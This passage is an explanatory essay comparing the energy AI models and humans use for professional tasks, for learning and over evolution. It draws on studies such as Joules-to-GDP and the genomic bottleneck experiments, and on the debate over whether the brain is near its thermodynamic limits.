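The coding-agent figure comes from one person's records. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (August 2026), Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens. About 96% of the tokens were earlier context that the agent reread at each step, and only 0.4% were text it wrote. He estimated that the work used 170 kWh, or 150 Wh per prompt.

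The token counts are exact, but nobody outside the AI companies knows how much energy a token takes. Hausfather tried three published sets of conversion factors. One came from Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, who started from Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-4o uses 40 Wh on a query with about 100,000 tokens of input and 530 of output. Anthropic charges five times as much for an output token as for an input token, so Couch assumed that it also takes five times the energy:

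$$\frac{40\ \text{Wh}}{0.1 + 5 \times 0.00053\ \text{million tokens}} \approx 390\ \text{Wh per million input tokens}.$$

For tokens the model has already processed, Couch again followed the price list and assumed each uses a tenth of the energy of a fresh input token. Prices also reflect business strategy, and he calls this use of them "pretty silly". The uncertainty about re-read tokens matters most because there are so many of them. Hausfather's range of 60 to 290 Wh comes largely from varying the energy per re-read token from 1% to 25% of that for a fresh one.

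How people use the agent affects energy use even more. Couch's median session took 41 Wh and included five messages from him, or about 8 Wh per message. Hausfather's median session took 600 Wh. Bahi's figure of 321 Wh per session is just the midpoint of these two medians.

A few very large tasks can also pull an average far above the energy of a typical task. Garland and Heneghan (2026) modelled AI use at Australian universities and found that the most demanding 10% of requests took about 60% of the energy (*Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*). Hausfather's 150 Wh is an average of this kind, and he used 11 kWh on his heaviest day.

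Neither Couch nor Hausfather recorded how long the work would have taken without AI. If a 150 Wh task replaced a full day of programming, the agent used about as much energy as the programmer's brain would have. If it replaced twenty minutes, the agent used more than twenty times as much as the brain would have.

### A test on professional work

Anand made an informal comparison that does include human time. A professional task like those in GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark based on real work, takes a person nearly seven hours, during which the brain uses about 135 Wh. Anand compared this with public estimates of 50 to 500 Wh for an AI agent and concluded that the two are roughly similar.

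Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026), in *Joules-to-GDP*, replaced such estimates with measurements. They used 220 GDPval tasks, five from each of 44 occupations. The tasks included designing a part, planning a factory schedule and turning an investigator's notes into a report. For each task, they had a deliverable that an expert had produced without AI, and they knew how long the expert had taken.

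The researchers ran five models with downloadable weights so that they could measure the hardware's energy use themselves. Each model could use a command line and edit files. The servers handled up to 20 tasks at once, and the researchers recorded the energy used by the GPUs, CPUs and memory until the last task in the batch had finished. They divided the energy used at each moment equally among the tasks still running, so their totals include failed attempts and time spent waiting for tools.

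Another AI model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared the machine's deliverable with the expert's, without labels showing which was which, and chose the better one or declared a tie. A win or a tie for the machine counted as a success.

Zeinali and colleagues weighted the averages in the table by each occupation's economic importance. The last column shows the energy used in all attempts divided by the expert time that successful attempts saved, after subtracting the time the machine took.

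| Model | Energy per attempt | Machine's time | Energy per expert hour saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 119 Wh | 23 min | 73 Wh |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 143 Wh | 51 min | 114 Wh |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27 Wh | 8 min | 26 Wh |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38 Wh | 22 min | 44 Wh |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 29 Wh | 15 min | 34 Wh |

GLM 5.2, which saved the most expert time, used an average of 0.430 megajoules (119 Wh) per attempt. That would run a 20 W brain for six hours or a 100 W body for 1.2 hours. The experts spent less than six hours on most of the tasks, with a median of 2.34 hours and an average of about 3.2 hours on the tasks where GLM 5.2 succeeded.

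These figures need one more correction, because GLM 5.2 won or tied on only 128 of the 220 tasks, or 58%. Spreading the energy of all its attempts over the successful ones gives

$$\frac{119\ \text{Wh}}{0.58} \approx 206\ \text{Wh per success}.$$

An expert's brain uses 64 Wh in 3.2 hours, and the whole body uses 320 Wh. So GLM 5.2 used about 3.2 times as much energy per success as the brain, and about two-thirds as much as the body.

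The choice of model makes a large difference to energy use. Gemma 4 31B saved about two-thirds as much expert time as GLM 5.2 but used only 26 Wh for each hour saved, which is close to the 20 Wh a brain uses in an hour.

Hardware matters about as much. Qwen3.6-27B used 24 Wh per expert hour saved on one B200, 38 Wh on one H100, 114 Wh on eight H100s and 220 Wh on one AMD accelerator. Using eight H100s instead of one shortened the work by only 22%, because the tools still took time to run and the chips had to exchange data, but all eight drew power throughout. The highest of the four figures is about nine times the lowest, which is a larger gap than a threefold difference between a machine and a brain.

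The time humans take is also uncertain. Anand's seven hours is more than twice the 3.2 hours in *Joules-to-GDP*. If seven hours were right for these tasks, GLM 5.2 would use only about 1.5 times as much energy as the brain.

The judging is the weakest part of the study. Human experts reviewed 32 of GLM 5.2's results and agreed with the AI judge on 23, or 72%. In one study of similar judgments, people agreed with each other 65% of the time. But 32 cases are too few to show whether the judge overstated the success rate. If the true rate were 40%, the energy per success would rise to about 300 Wh. GLM 5.2 was also inconsistent. The judge gave the model's two independent attempts at a task the same verdict only 78% of the time.

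### Where the boundary lies

The answer also depends on what each side's energy figure includes. Google reports 0.24 Wh for a typical Gemini prompt when it counts the whole operation, but 0.10 Wh when it counts only the active accelerators. Part of the difference arises because the lower figure is based on especially busy machines in Google's most efficient data centres.

Zeinali and colleagues measured the energy used by most of the server, but not by the rest of the building. Bahi multiplies a server's energy by 1.13 to include cooling and other building loads, and an accelerator's energy by 1.72 to include the rest of the server as well as those loads. Using these factors, GLM 5.2's 206 Wh corresponds to about 135 Wh for the accelerators alone and 233 Wh with building loads included. Garland and Heneghan also add 31% for networking, uneven demand and spare machines, which brings the total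 to 305 Wh.

For humans, the broadest measure of energy use with a good figure is a person's share of national electricity. Hunner (2026) puts US generation at 12,712 kWh per person per year, an average of 1.45 kW. A complete energy footprint would be larger because it would include fuel for cars and heating.

The table shows the machine's energy per success divided by the person's energy over 3.2 hours. A ratio above 1 means the machine used more.

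| What counts for the machine | Brain, 64 Wh | Body, 320 Wh | Share of US electricity, 4,640 Wh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 135 Wh | 2.1 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Server, 206 Wh | 3.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Building, 233 Wh | 3.6 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| Building, network and spare capacity, 305 Wh | 4.8 | 0.95 | 0.07 |

For the same work, the machine uses anywhere from nearly five times as much energy as a person to less than a thirtieth as much, depending on what is counted on each side. The fairest comparisons draw the boundary about equally wide on both sides, such as chips against the brain (2.1) or the building against the body (0.73). The last column makes the machine look too efficient, because a person's share of national electricity includes factories, street lighting and the data centres themselves, while the machine's side leaves out even the manufacture of its chips.

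These figures also leave out the expert's computer. Zeinali and colleagues assume that a laptop in active use draws 30 W, which is more than the brain draws. Over 3.2 hours the laptop would use 96 Wh, bringing the total for brain and laptop to 160 Wh. GLM 5.2's server used only 1.3 times as much.

### Failures and human checking

The figure of 206 Wh per success assumes that telling the successes from the failures takes no energy. In practice, a person would have to check the results and redo the bad ones. Zeinali and colleagues did not measure this work.

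Suppose GLM 5.2 attempts 100 tasks. A person spends half an hour checking each result, then does the 42 failed tasks from scratch at 3.2 hours each. The machine uses 11.9 kWh. The person works 184 hours and uses 18.4 kWh, counting the whole body, so the total is 30.4 kWh. A person who did all 100 tasks alone would use 32 kWh. Checking and redoing the work therefore removes almost all of the energy saving, and if checking took more than about 40 minutes per task, using the machine would take more energy than working alone. If only the person's brain is counted, the machine and person together use 15.6 kWh, compared with 6.4 kWh for the person alone.

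Repeated attempts are an inefficient way to solve this problem. When Zeinali and colleagues ran GLM 5.2 four times on every task and counted a success if any attempt won or tied, energy use quadrupled but the expert time saved rose by only about a quarter. Somebody would still have to find the good result among the four. Stopping at the first success would save energy, but it would require a reliable way to recognise success.

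Many experts already work with AI, which makes them harder to match. Zeinali and colleagues also had work from experts who had used Anthropic's Claude models. These experts took about 23% less time on average, and GLM 5.2 matched their work only about half as often as it matched that of unassisted experts. Compared with the assisted experts, GLM 5.2 used 207 Wh for each hour saved, twice what a human body uses in an hour. The energy Claude used should also be counted on the assisted experts' side, but Zeinali and colleagues did not measure it.

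### A person who has to eat anyway

People use most of their brain's and body's energy whether or not they are working, so counting all of it may seem unfair. Over 3.2 hours, hard thinking adds only about 3 Wh to what the brain uses at rest. GLM 5.2's 206 Wh is more than 60 times that. The 3 Wh figure is a better comparison than the brain's full 64 Wh or the body's 320 Wh for estimating how much extra energy society uses in the short run when a machine takes over a task, because the person still eats. Any energy saving would have to come from things like the expert's laptop or commute.

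But this way of counting assigns almost no energy to a person's work, even though people can do only a limited amount of it. An expert who no longer has to write a report can spend the three hours on something else, so the person's time is what matters to an organisation that wants both jobs done. The count could even include the energy the person uses outside working hours. Someone who works eight hours a day and uses 100 W around the clock needs 300 Wh for every hour worked, so 3.2 hours of work takes 960 Wh. That is well above the machine's figure, even when that figure includes spare capacity.

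The brain's full 20 W is the most natural figure for judging whether machines can match its efficiency, because the small increase during hard thought leaves out the power needed to maintain a brain that can do the work.

### Tasks that suit machines

Benchmarks over-represent work that is easy to hand to a machine. A GDPval task comes with written instructions and all the necessary files, and it ends in a deliverable that somebody can grade. Much professional work, however, consists of finding out what a client really wants or which colleague has the missing figures. Zeinali and colleagues have assembled 83 further tasks that involve more source material and take experts a median of four hours, but report no energy results for them.

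Within GDPval, GLM 5.2's energy efficiency varies widely between groups of occupations. It used about 1.6 times as much energy per success as the expert's brain in architecture and engineering, but about 7 times as much in healthcare, where it won or tied on only 28% of tasks. In healthcare, law, sales and office administration, it used more energy per success than the expert's whole body. With only five tasks per occupation, the exact ratios are unreliable, but they suggest that failures greatly increase the energy used per success. If a machine almost never succeeds at a kind of work, its energy per success is very high even when each attempt uses little.

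Some human abilities cannot yet be compared fairly with AI. GDPval includes registered nurses, but its tasks produce documents and other files, so they do not test whether a machine could care for a patient on a ward. Olin-Ammentorp notes that natural environments remain difficult for AI, and a robot working in one would also need energy for its motors and sensors. A task lasting a few hours also does not test whether a machine could manage a team for a year and keep learning from its mistakes. People can apply what they learn straight away, whereas a language model normally needs separate training to change its weights.

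## The energy cost of learning

The energy a person or a machine uses to do a task doesn't include the energy used to learn it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, raised this point in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak*, an interviewer had asked him about claims that one ChatGPT query uses as much energy as several smartphone charges.

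### What Altman compared

Altman objected to comparing the energy used to train a model with the energy a person uses on "one inference query". "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said, citing "20 years of life and all of the food you eat during that time". He also counted the evolution of the hundred billion people who have ever lived, who learned to avoid predators and do science.

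Altman then said that AI had "probably" caught up in energy efficiency, but reports differ on what he meant. Landymore's *Sam Altman Fumes That It Takes Longer to Train a Human* places the claim directly after his remarks on childhood and evolution, as if AI had caught up once the energy they took was counted. Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by Sam Altman* interprets the claim as a comparison of the total energy needed to produce a human expert and a machine expert. TweakTown's *OpenAI boss says AI is energy efficient* includes a sentence that the other two omit, in which Altman says the fair comparison is how much energy ChatGPT needs "once a model is trained to answer that question, versus a human". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*, and Outlook Business' *Sam Altman argues AI training is energy-efficient* also report that he was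 comparing the energy used to answer a question.

The longer quotation supports the second reading. Altman complained that people count the energy used for learning for the machine but not for the person, and the obvious remedy is to leave it out for both. TweakTown accuses him of counting the person's training but not the model's, which would be just as lopsided. His wording doesn't rule out that comparison, but he doesn't say he is making it.

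Other critics objected to the comparison itself. Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist at the software company Zoho, said he did not want to see technology equated with human beings. Landymore argued that the energy spent on raising people at least keeps civilisation going, and asked why AI companies don't disclose their energy bills if their systems are so efficient. Outlook Business reports that Altman conceded that AI's total energy use is a fair concern because usage is growing so fast.

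### A childhood and a training run

At 100 W, a human body uses

$$100\ \text{W} \times 20 \times 8{,}766\ \text{h} \approx 17.5\ \text{MWh}$$

in 20 years, and a 20 W brain uses 3.5 MWh. The first figure is somewhat high, because small children's bodies use less than 100 W.

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 310 GWh to train Grok 4, a frontier model released in July 2025. The estimate assumes 246 million H100 chip-hours, a figure derived from what is known about the previous model, Grok 3, and from assumptions about how far xAI scaled up its training. This works out to 1.26 kW for each 700 W chip, which is reasonable once servers and cooling are included.

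The number of childhoods this equals depends on which of a person's energy uses we count. Ostrovsky says the same training run used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. That is 77.5 MWh per person, about six times the electricity the US generates per person, so the figure appears to include fuel for heating and transport.

| What counts for the person | Energy over 20 years | People raised on the energy of one Grok 4 run |
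|---|---|---|
| Brain | 3.5 MWh | 88,000 |
| Body | 17.5 MWh | 17,700 |
| Share of US electricity | 254 MWh | 1,200 |
| Share of all US energy use | 1,550 MWh | 200 |

The estimate for AI is also incomplete, because it leaves out experiments and unreleased models. Ostrovsky reports that final training runs account for less than a quarter of research and development computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. If xAI is similar, developing Grok 4 took more than 1,200 GWh, or about 70,000 times the energy a human body uses during childhood. Newer models have probably used more, since the power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year.

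The energy needed to train smaller models is much closer to what a person uses. Olin-Ammentorp finds that 25 years of human life use about as much energy as training a model with 10 billion weights. He counts the whole body's energy, because people use their bodies to gather the information they learn from. At 100 W, the body uses 22 MWh over 25 years, about 1/14,000 of the Grok 4 estimate. A model of that size can't do everything a 25-year-old can, so the match doesn't show that machines learn as efficiently as people.

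### Spreading the cost over many tasks

A developer trains a model once and can then copy it. Reading a 70 GB model from an H100's memory takes at most about 15 J. Even if sending it to another data centre took a thousand times as much energy, the copy would use about 4 Wh, whereas training another person takes another 17.5 MWh.

Dividing the training energy among all the tasks a model does is called amortisation. If training takes $E_{\text{train}}$, the model does $n$ tasks before its developer retires it, and each task takes $e$ to run, then the full energy per task is

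$$E_{\text{task}} = \frac{E_{\text{train}}}{n} + e.$$

The table gives the first term for a 310 GWh training run. Replacing the model more often reduces $n$ and raises the energy per task in proportion.

| Time until replacement | 1 billion tasks a year | 10 billion tasks a year | 100 billion tasks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1,240 Wh | 124 Wh | 12 Wh |
| 1 year | 310 Wh | 31 Wh | 3 Wh |
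| 3 years | 103 Wh | 10 Wh | 1 Wh |

Every figure in the table exceeds the energy needed to produce a short chat answer, which is about a third of a watt-hour. But chatbots can spread their training energy over a very large number of messages. ChatGPT had roughly 1 billion weekly users in June 2026. If each sent ten messages a week, one model serving them all for a year would answer 520 billion messages, and a training run like Grok 4's would add 0.6 Wh to each. Replacing the model every three months would raise that to 2.4 Wh.

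The 17.5 MWh a person uses in childhood can be spread over a career in the same way. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years works 80,000 hours, so childhood adds 219 Wh to each hour of work. The professional tasks on which GLM 5.2 succeeded in *Joules-to-GDP* take a person 3.2 hours on average, so childhood adds about 700 Wh to such a task, or 140 Wh if only the brain's energy is counted.

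A model that took 310 GWh to train would have to do about 440 million such tasks to bring its training energy below 700 Wh per task. That is as much work as 700,000 people do in a year. If the developer replaced the model every three months, each model would have to do the work of 2.8 million people while it was in service. Including the failed experiments would multiply both numbers by at least four. A model with only a few thousand users would do far too few tasks to get below 700 Wh.

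The share can also be estimated from the industry's overall power use. Epoch AI found that AI's power demand was split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference, at a time when American AI data centres had about 5 GW of capacity. Development therefore used two watt-hours for every one used to answer requests. Including development at that rate would raise GLM 5.2's energy use from 206 Wh to about 620 Wh per successful task. Including learning raises the person's energy use by a similar factor, from 64 to 204 Wh for the brain and from 320 to 1,020 Wh for the body. The machine would then use 3 times as much energy as the brain and 0.6 times as much as the body, almost the same ratios as without learning.

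That agreement is partly luck, because the split describes an industry that was building ahead of demand, and developing GLM 5.2 may have used much less energy. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot's reply uses about 0.6 Wh including a share of development, less than twice the usual estimate for producing the answer alone. With that smaller multiplier, GLM 5.2 would use about 1.8 times as much energy as the brain and 0.4 times as much as the body.

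### Learning from less

A model takes in far more language than a child does. At 200 words a minute, two hours of continuous speech a day adds up to 175 million words in 20 years. Hearing speech for all 16 waking hours would raise the total to 1.4 billion words, or 2.8 billion tokens at two tokens per word. Reading is faster than listening, but hardly anyone does either all day, so 2.8 billion tokens is a generous estimate.

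Training a network on one token takes about six operations per weight. Two of them produce the prediction, and the other four go back through the network to work out how each weight should change. For a model with $N$ weights trained on $D$ tokens, on hardware that performs $\eta$ operations per joule, the energy is therefore

$$E_{\text{train}} \approx \frac{6ND}{\eta}.$$

Ostrovsky says recent frontier training uses about $10^{26}$ operations and a significant share of all the text on the internet. A model that used a trillion weights for every token would reach $10^{26}$ operations after about 17 trillion tokens. That is 6,000 times as much text as the tireless listener hears, and nearly 50,000 times as much as the child who hears two hours of speech a day.

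Energy is proportional to $D$ in the formula, so learning the same things from a thousandth of the text would cut a 310 GWh run to 310 MWh, or about 18 childhoods. Grok 4's training run used 88,000 times as much energy as a brain uses in 20 years. If it trained on something like 17 trillion tokens, the amount of text would account for most of that gap, a factor of 6,000, and the energy per token for the remaining factor of about 15. This split is rough, because xAI's models may use fewer weights at a time, and some of the training was probably on text the model generated itself.

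The brain may also save energy each time it learns something. Standard training uses all the data to calculate an adjustment for every weight, while Olin-Ammentorp says the brain changes only the regions involved in a particular experience. He says nobody has yet found an efficient and effective way for a large language model to choose which weights to update.

Comparing word counts exaggerates the child's advantage. Children also learn by seeing, touching and experimenting with objects, none of which is counted in the 2.8 billion tokens, and they start with a brain that evolution has already organised. A frontier model also learns law, organic chemistry and dozens of languages, which no person does in 20 years, and this breadth accounts for some of the extra text it needs. A model that only had to do one profession might need much less text.

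### Learning on the job

People keep learning while they work, and this barely raises their brains' power use. Olin-Ammentorp lists learning that takes seconds, such as remembering what somebody just said, learning that takes hours, as the brain consolidates the day during sleep, and learning that takes days to months of practice. The whole body uses 0.8 kWh during eight hours of sleep and 73 kWh in a month, but a person would use most of that even without learning.

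One way to teach a deployed model something new is to put the information in its context, the text it reads before answering. By Couch's conversion factors, reading a 100,000-token company handbook takes about 39 Wh the first time and 3.9 Wh each time after that. After 1,000 requests, rereading has used nearly 4 kWh, and the model still hasn't learned the handbook the way an employee would.

The other way is to change the weights. For a model with 70 billion weights, one training pass over the handbook takes $6 \times 7\times10^{10} \times 10^{5} = 4.2\times10^{16}$ operations. An H100 working at 20% of its rated speed would take 210 seconds and, at 1.26 kW, use about 73 Wh. That is about as much energy as 19 rereadings, although the two estimates are for different models. Even ten passes would use less energy than the 1,000 requests did.

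Continual learning therefore uses a lot of energy because of the effects of each small update, rather than the arithmetic of the update itself. New training can damage what the model already knew, so someone has to test it again. Giving each customer a model with its own weights also loses much of the benefit of batching, which cut the energy per token ninefold in the earlier H100 example. Developers can reduce this loss by training a small set of extra weights for each customer and sharing the rest. When everyone can use the new knowledge, copying gives machines an advantage, because one update serves every user while people have to teach one another.

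### The energy bill of human history

Altman's hundred billion ancestors would add a great deal to the human side. If they lived for an average of 30 years at 100 W, they used

$$10^{11} \times 30 \times 8{,}766\ \text{h} \times 100\ \text{W} \approx 2.6\times10^{18}\ \text{Wh},$$

which is about 8.5 million times the Grok 4 estimate. The average lifespan is a guess, but doubling it would only double the total. Including the animals that came before humans would raise it far more, since brains evolved over hundreds of millions of years.

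Attributing that whole sum to one person makes no more sense than attributing all the energy used to train Grok 4 to one answer. Divided among the 8 billion people alive now, it comes to about 330 MWh each, or as much energy as 19 childhoods use. People also used most of that energy to stay alive, and would have done so even if no one had discovered anything.

Tom's Hardware's *AI energy efficiency comparisons ‘unfair’ bleats Sam Altman* points out that people invented computers too, so AI's total should also include the energy used during human evolution and periods such as the Renaissance. A language model depends on this history even more directly because it learns from what people wrote. Its training text contains the results of human experiments, in languages that took thousands of generations to develop. Although the model doesn't inherit a human genome, it depends on text written by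 people who did.

A comparison used to decide how to get the next piece of work done should leave out the energy already spent on the history behind humans and AI, because nobody will have to spend it again. It should still count the 20 years of food the next worker will need and the training run the next model will need.

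## Whether evolution's head start makes the brain hard to match

Nobody has to spend evolution's energy again, but every newborn inherits what evolution produced. Proponents of the argument from evolution say that engineers have no such inheritance. They claim that natural selection came close to the best achievable design, and that engineers have neither a comparable search nor a shortcut to its results. They often defend both claims by saying that evolution compressed a great deal into the brain, a statement that can mean several things.

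### What evolutionary compression can mean

One meaning of evolution's head start is that selection made the brain use little energy, by giving it short wires and neurons that are mostly silent. This directly explains the brain's low power use, but not its fast learning. A device can run on very little energy without learning anything, as a digital watch does.

Compression can also mean that a short genome specifies a large brain. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so carries two bits:

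$$\frac{3.1\times10^{9} \times 2\ \text{bits}}{8\ \text{bits per byte}} \approx 0.78\ \text{GB}.$$

The brain's synapses can hold an estimated 59 to 590 TB, or 76,000 to 760,000 times as much as the genome. A short genome doesn't lower the brain's power use, just as zipping a program doesn't change how much electricity it uses when it runs. A short genome might help with learning, though, if the rules that fit into it are general.

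Other people mean that each newborn inherits the results of evolution's very long search. Zador and colleagues describe the genome's rules as the product of "uncountable" training trials, and point out that the visual cortex contains edge detectors before an animal learns any particular task. This inheritance could explain why children learn from so little data. It explains the brain's low power use only because energy was scarce during the search, so animals that used less of it left more offspring.

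The length of the genome is also a poor guide to how hard the search was. A lock's 40-digit combination fits on a slip of paper, but finding it by trial and error could take longer than the age of the universe.

### The genomic bottleneck

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, calls the mismatch between genome and brain the genomic bottleneck and measures it by the bits needed to specify the brain's wiring. Identifying one target among $10^{11}$ neurons takes about 37 bits, so a list of $10^{14}$ connections would take $3.7\times10^{15}$ bits. Zador says the genome is at least six orders of magnitude too small to hold this list, though his figures give a factor of about 600,000. The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* can hold some 200 million bits, far more than the roughly 91,000 needed for a table showing which of its 302 neurons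 connect to which.

A human genome therefore has to contain rules for growing a brain, such as which kinds of cell connect to which. *The Genomic Code* (2024) compares the genome to the compressed layer inside an image-generating network, which the network uses to produce new pictures that resemble its training examples without copying them.

Zador thinks such rules account for most of what animals can do. A colt walks within hours of birth. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. In his view, animals learn quickly because of the wiring they are born with, and AI researchers who credit the brain's abilities to a cleverer learning algorithm are mostly mistaken. He also suspects that the bottleneck is useful, because it favours general rules over memorised details. Much longer genomes are possible, since the marbled lungfish's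 is more than 40 times the size of ours.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested the idea on artificial networks (Zador was one of the researchers). They paired each large network with much smaller "genomic" networks and trained them in alternation:

1. The large network trains briefly on a task, such as recognising handwritten digits.
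2. A genomic network learns to predict the large network's weights. Its input is a pair of binary labels, one for each of two neurons, and its output is the strength of the connection between them.
3. The genomic networks generate a complete new set of weights, which replaces the old one, and the cycle starts again.

On the digits, they ran 500 cycles, then tested the regenerated network before training it further. A network with random weights gets 10% of the digits right by chance.

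| Task | Compression | Correct before learning | Correct after full ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

The genomic networks use 1,973 numbers to encode the 636,010 in the digit network, a 322-fold compression. A network compressed about 3,500-fold still played a video game almost perfectly from the start.

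The compressed networks started with higher accuracy but did not learn faster. On the photographs, they followed the same learning curve as a network with random weights, starting from a later point. Results on new tasks were mixed. Genomic networks trained on digits slightly slowed the learning of clothing images. Those trained on photographs helped with house numbers as much as copying all the weights did, while transferring 92 times fewer values. With only the first layer transferred, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy.

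A short genome can give a network a head start and sometimes help it learn faster afterwards, but it doesn't reduce the power the network uses. The regenerated digit network still has all 636,010 parameters and does the same arithmetic on each image as a network trained normally.

The experiment is also far from the scale of a brain, which would need compression of 76,000-fold or more. And what the large network learned went straight back into its genome, whereas animals can't write what they learn into their DNA. Engineers can still do this in artificial networks, and some have already extended the method. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version that stores a probability distribution for each weight and works better at high compression. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports that heavily compressed recurrent networks, in which signals loop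 back, performed as well as directly trained ones on two tasks.

### Cannell's case that the brain is near the limit

Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* gives the most detailed defence of the claim that natural selection brought the brain close to the best achievable design. He asks how little power physics allows for the work the brain does.

1. A usable bit needs an energy of 0.1 to 1 electronvolt. At 0.1, a switch goes wrong about once in a hundred times.
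2. A wire behaves like a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and every tile spends that energy again to pass a bit along. Sending one bit therefore takes about $10^{-19}$ J per nanometre.
3. The brain's axons and dendrites have a total length of about a million kilometres, or $10^{18}$ nm, and carry some 10 bits a second. That takes $10 \times 10^{18} \times 10^{-19} = 1$ W.
4. A synaptic operation is roughly like multiplying two numbers at up to 8-bit precision. With analogue signals, this takes some 100,000 charged particles at 0.1 electronvolts each, or $1.6\times10^{-15}$ J. At $10^{14}$ operations a second, the synapses need 0.16 W. Cannell allows up to 1 W.
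5. Wires and synapses together therefore need between 1 and 2 W. Cannell assumes that the brain uses 10 W, which is within about a factor of ten of this minimum.

The conclusion applies only to a device of the brain's size. A smaller brain would have shorter wires, and Cannell thinks the brain is probably about ten times wider than it has to be. But a smaller brain would have less surface to lose heat through. He calculates that a brain a tenth as wide, still giving off 10 W, would reach about 1,180 K if it could cool only by radiation. He explains the brain's slowness in a similar way, since switching a thousand times faster would raise its power use to about 10 kW.

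Even if Cannell is right, engineers could still match the brain. By the same reasoning, he estimates that the GPUs of 2021 were only a factor of 10 to 100 from their own efficiency limits. On his account, brains and chips are both close to their limits, though the brain is somewhat closer.

### Why other estimates differ so much

Sandberg gets a very different answer by counting spikes. In one simple model of a neural network, about one bit of information disappears with each spike. If $10^{11}$ neurons fire once a second, the brain has to erase $10^{11}$ bits a second, and the least power that could do this is

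$$10^{11}\ \text{per second} \times 2.97\times10^{-21}\ \text{J} \approx 3\times10^{-10}\ \text{W}.$$

A 20 W brain uses 67 billion times as much. Sandberg's figures give a ratio more than twice as high because he puts the Landauer limit at $1.3\times10^{-21}$ J, which is what the formula gives with the base-10 logarithm of 2 instead of the natural one. With either value, the gap is about 11 orders of magnitude.

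The same paper contains a figure as small as Cannell's. Sandberg divides the brain's 20 W among 8,000 synapses per neuron. With the corrected limit, each synapse would have enough power for 8.4 million erasures a second. A detailed simulation of one synapse's electrical behaviour takes 1.2 million operations a second. If each operation erased one bit, the synapse would use only 7 times the energy the limit requires, or 17 times with Sandberg's value.

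Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, takes a middle position. In a passage that Cannell quotes in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he says the brain is about half a million times less efficient than the limit, because it has to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of axon and dendrite before the next spike. By contrast, he says, ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes ATP, may be close to perfectly efficient, but it is more than 1.5 billion years old. For a 20 W brain, his ratio would be correct if each synaptic operation had to erase about 130 bits.

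Cannell objected that a synapse does analogue multiplication, which takes far more energy than flipping a bit. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by DaemonicSigil, replied that physics doesn't require the multiplication to be analogue. A digital circuit could in principle multiply two 8-bit numbers using less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 10,000 in step 4. Even a wasteful circuit that erased 1,000 bits would need only about 20 electronvolts. DaemonicSigil added that a device can recover part of the energy it uses to hold a bit steady, and that moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

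The table applies these counts to the same brain, assuming 20 W and, where it matters, $10^{14}$ synaptic operations a second.

| Work the brain has to do | Least power | How far above it 20 W is |
|---|---|---|
| Erase one bit per spike | $3\times10^{-10}$ W | 67 billion times |
| One digital 8-bit multiplication per synaptic operation | $5\times10^{-6}$ W | 4 million times |
| One analogue 8-bit multiplication per synaptic operation | 0.16 W | 125 times |
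| The same, plus Cannell's wires | 1.2 W | 17 times |
| Simulate every synapse in electrical detail | 2.9 W | 7 times |

The rows count different things, so measuring the brain's power more carefully wouldn't narrow this range. The top row counts everything a neuron does between spikes as avoidable, while the bottom row counts the electrical behaviour of every patch of membrane as part of the computation. Cannell's figure assumes analogue multiplication and wires that lose energy at every step, and he conceded to another commenter on DaemonicSigil's post that he should speak of "limits for conventional computation".

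Even that narrower claim depends heavily on the wires, which make up most of his minimum. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports the outcome of a 2023 contest to check his physics. Steven Byrnes, one of the winners, rejected the idea that each nanometre of wire handles its own bit. When the voltage at one end of a 0.1-millimetre wire rises over 0.1 nanoseconds, it rises along the whole wire at practically the same time, so no nanometre of wire has to copy anything from its neighbour. Byrnes also describes the dispute in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, and says he doesn't think it matters directly for the risks of AI.

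Another entry tested Cannell's minimum on a real coaxial cable, 100 metres long. If 1 W goes in, the cable loses 0.906 W as heat and can carry up to 160 billion bits a second:

$$\frac{0.906\ \text{W}}{1.6\times10^{11}\ \text{bits/s} \times 10^{5}\ \text{mm}} \approx 5.7\times10^{-17}\ \text{J per bit per mm}.$$

Cannell's lowest figure for wires is about 175 times that. The example shows that his minimum isn't a law of physics, but a coaxial cable is much too thick to wire a brain or a chip, so it doesn't show how to do better at that scale. The contest's organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's views, came to think that the tile model "seems likely invalid", though he judged the entries as a layman.

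The brain may well be close to the best achievable design for a machine of its size that sends signals down thin, lossy wires, but nothing in thermodynamics implies that it is close to the best of all possible machines. Natural selection also did not minimise energy use alone, since well-fed mice use more energy than they have to and see more sharply as a result.

### What it would take to repeat evolution

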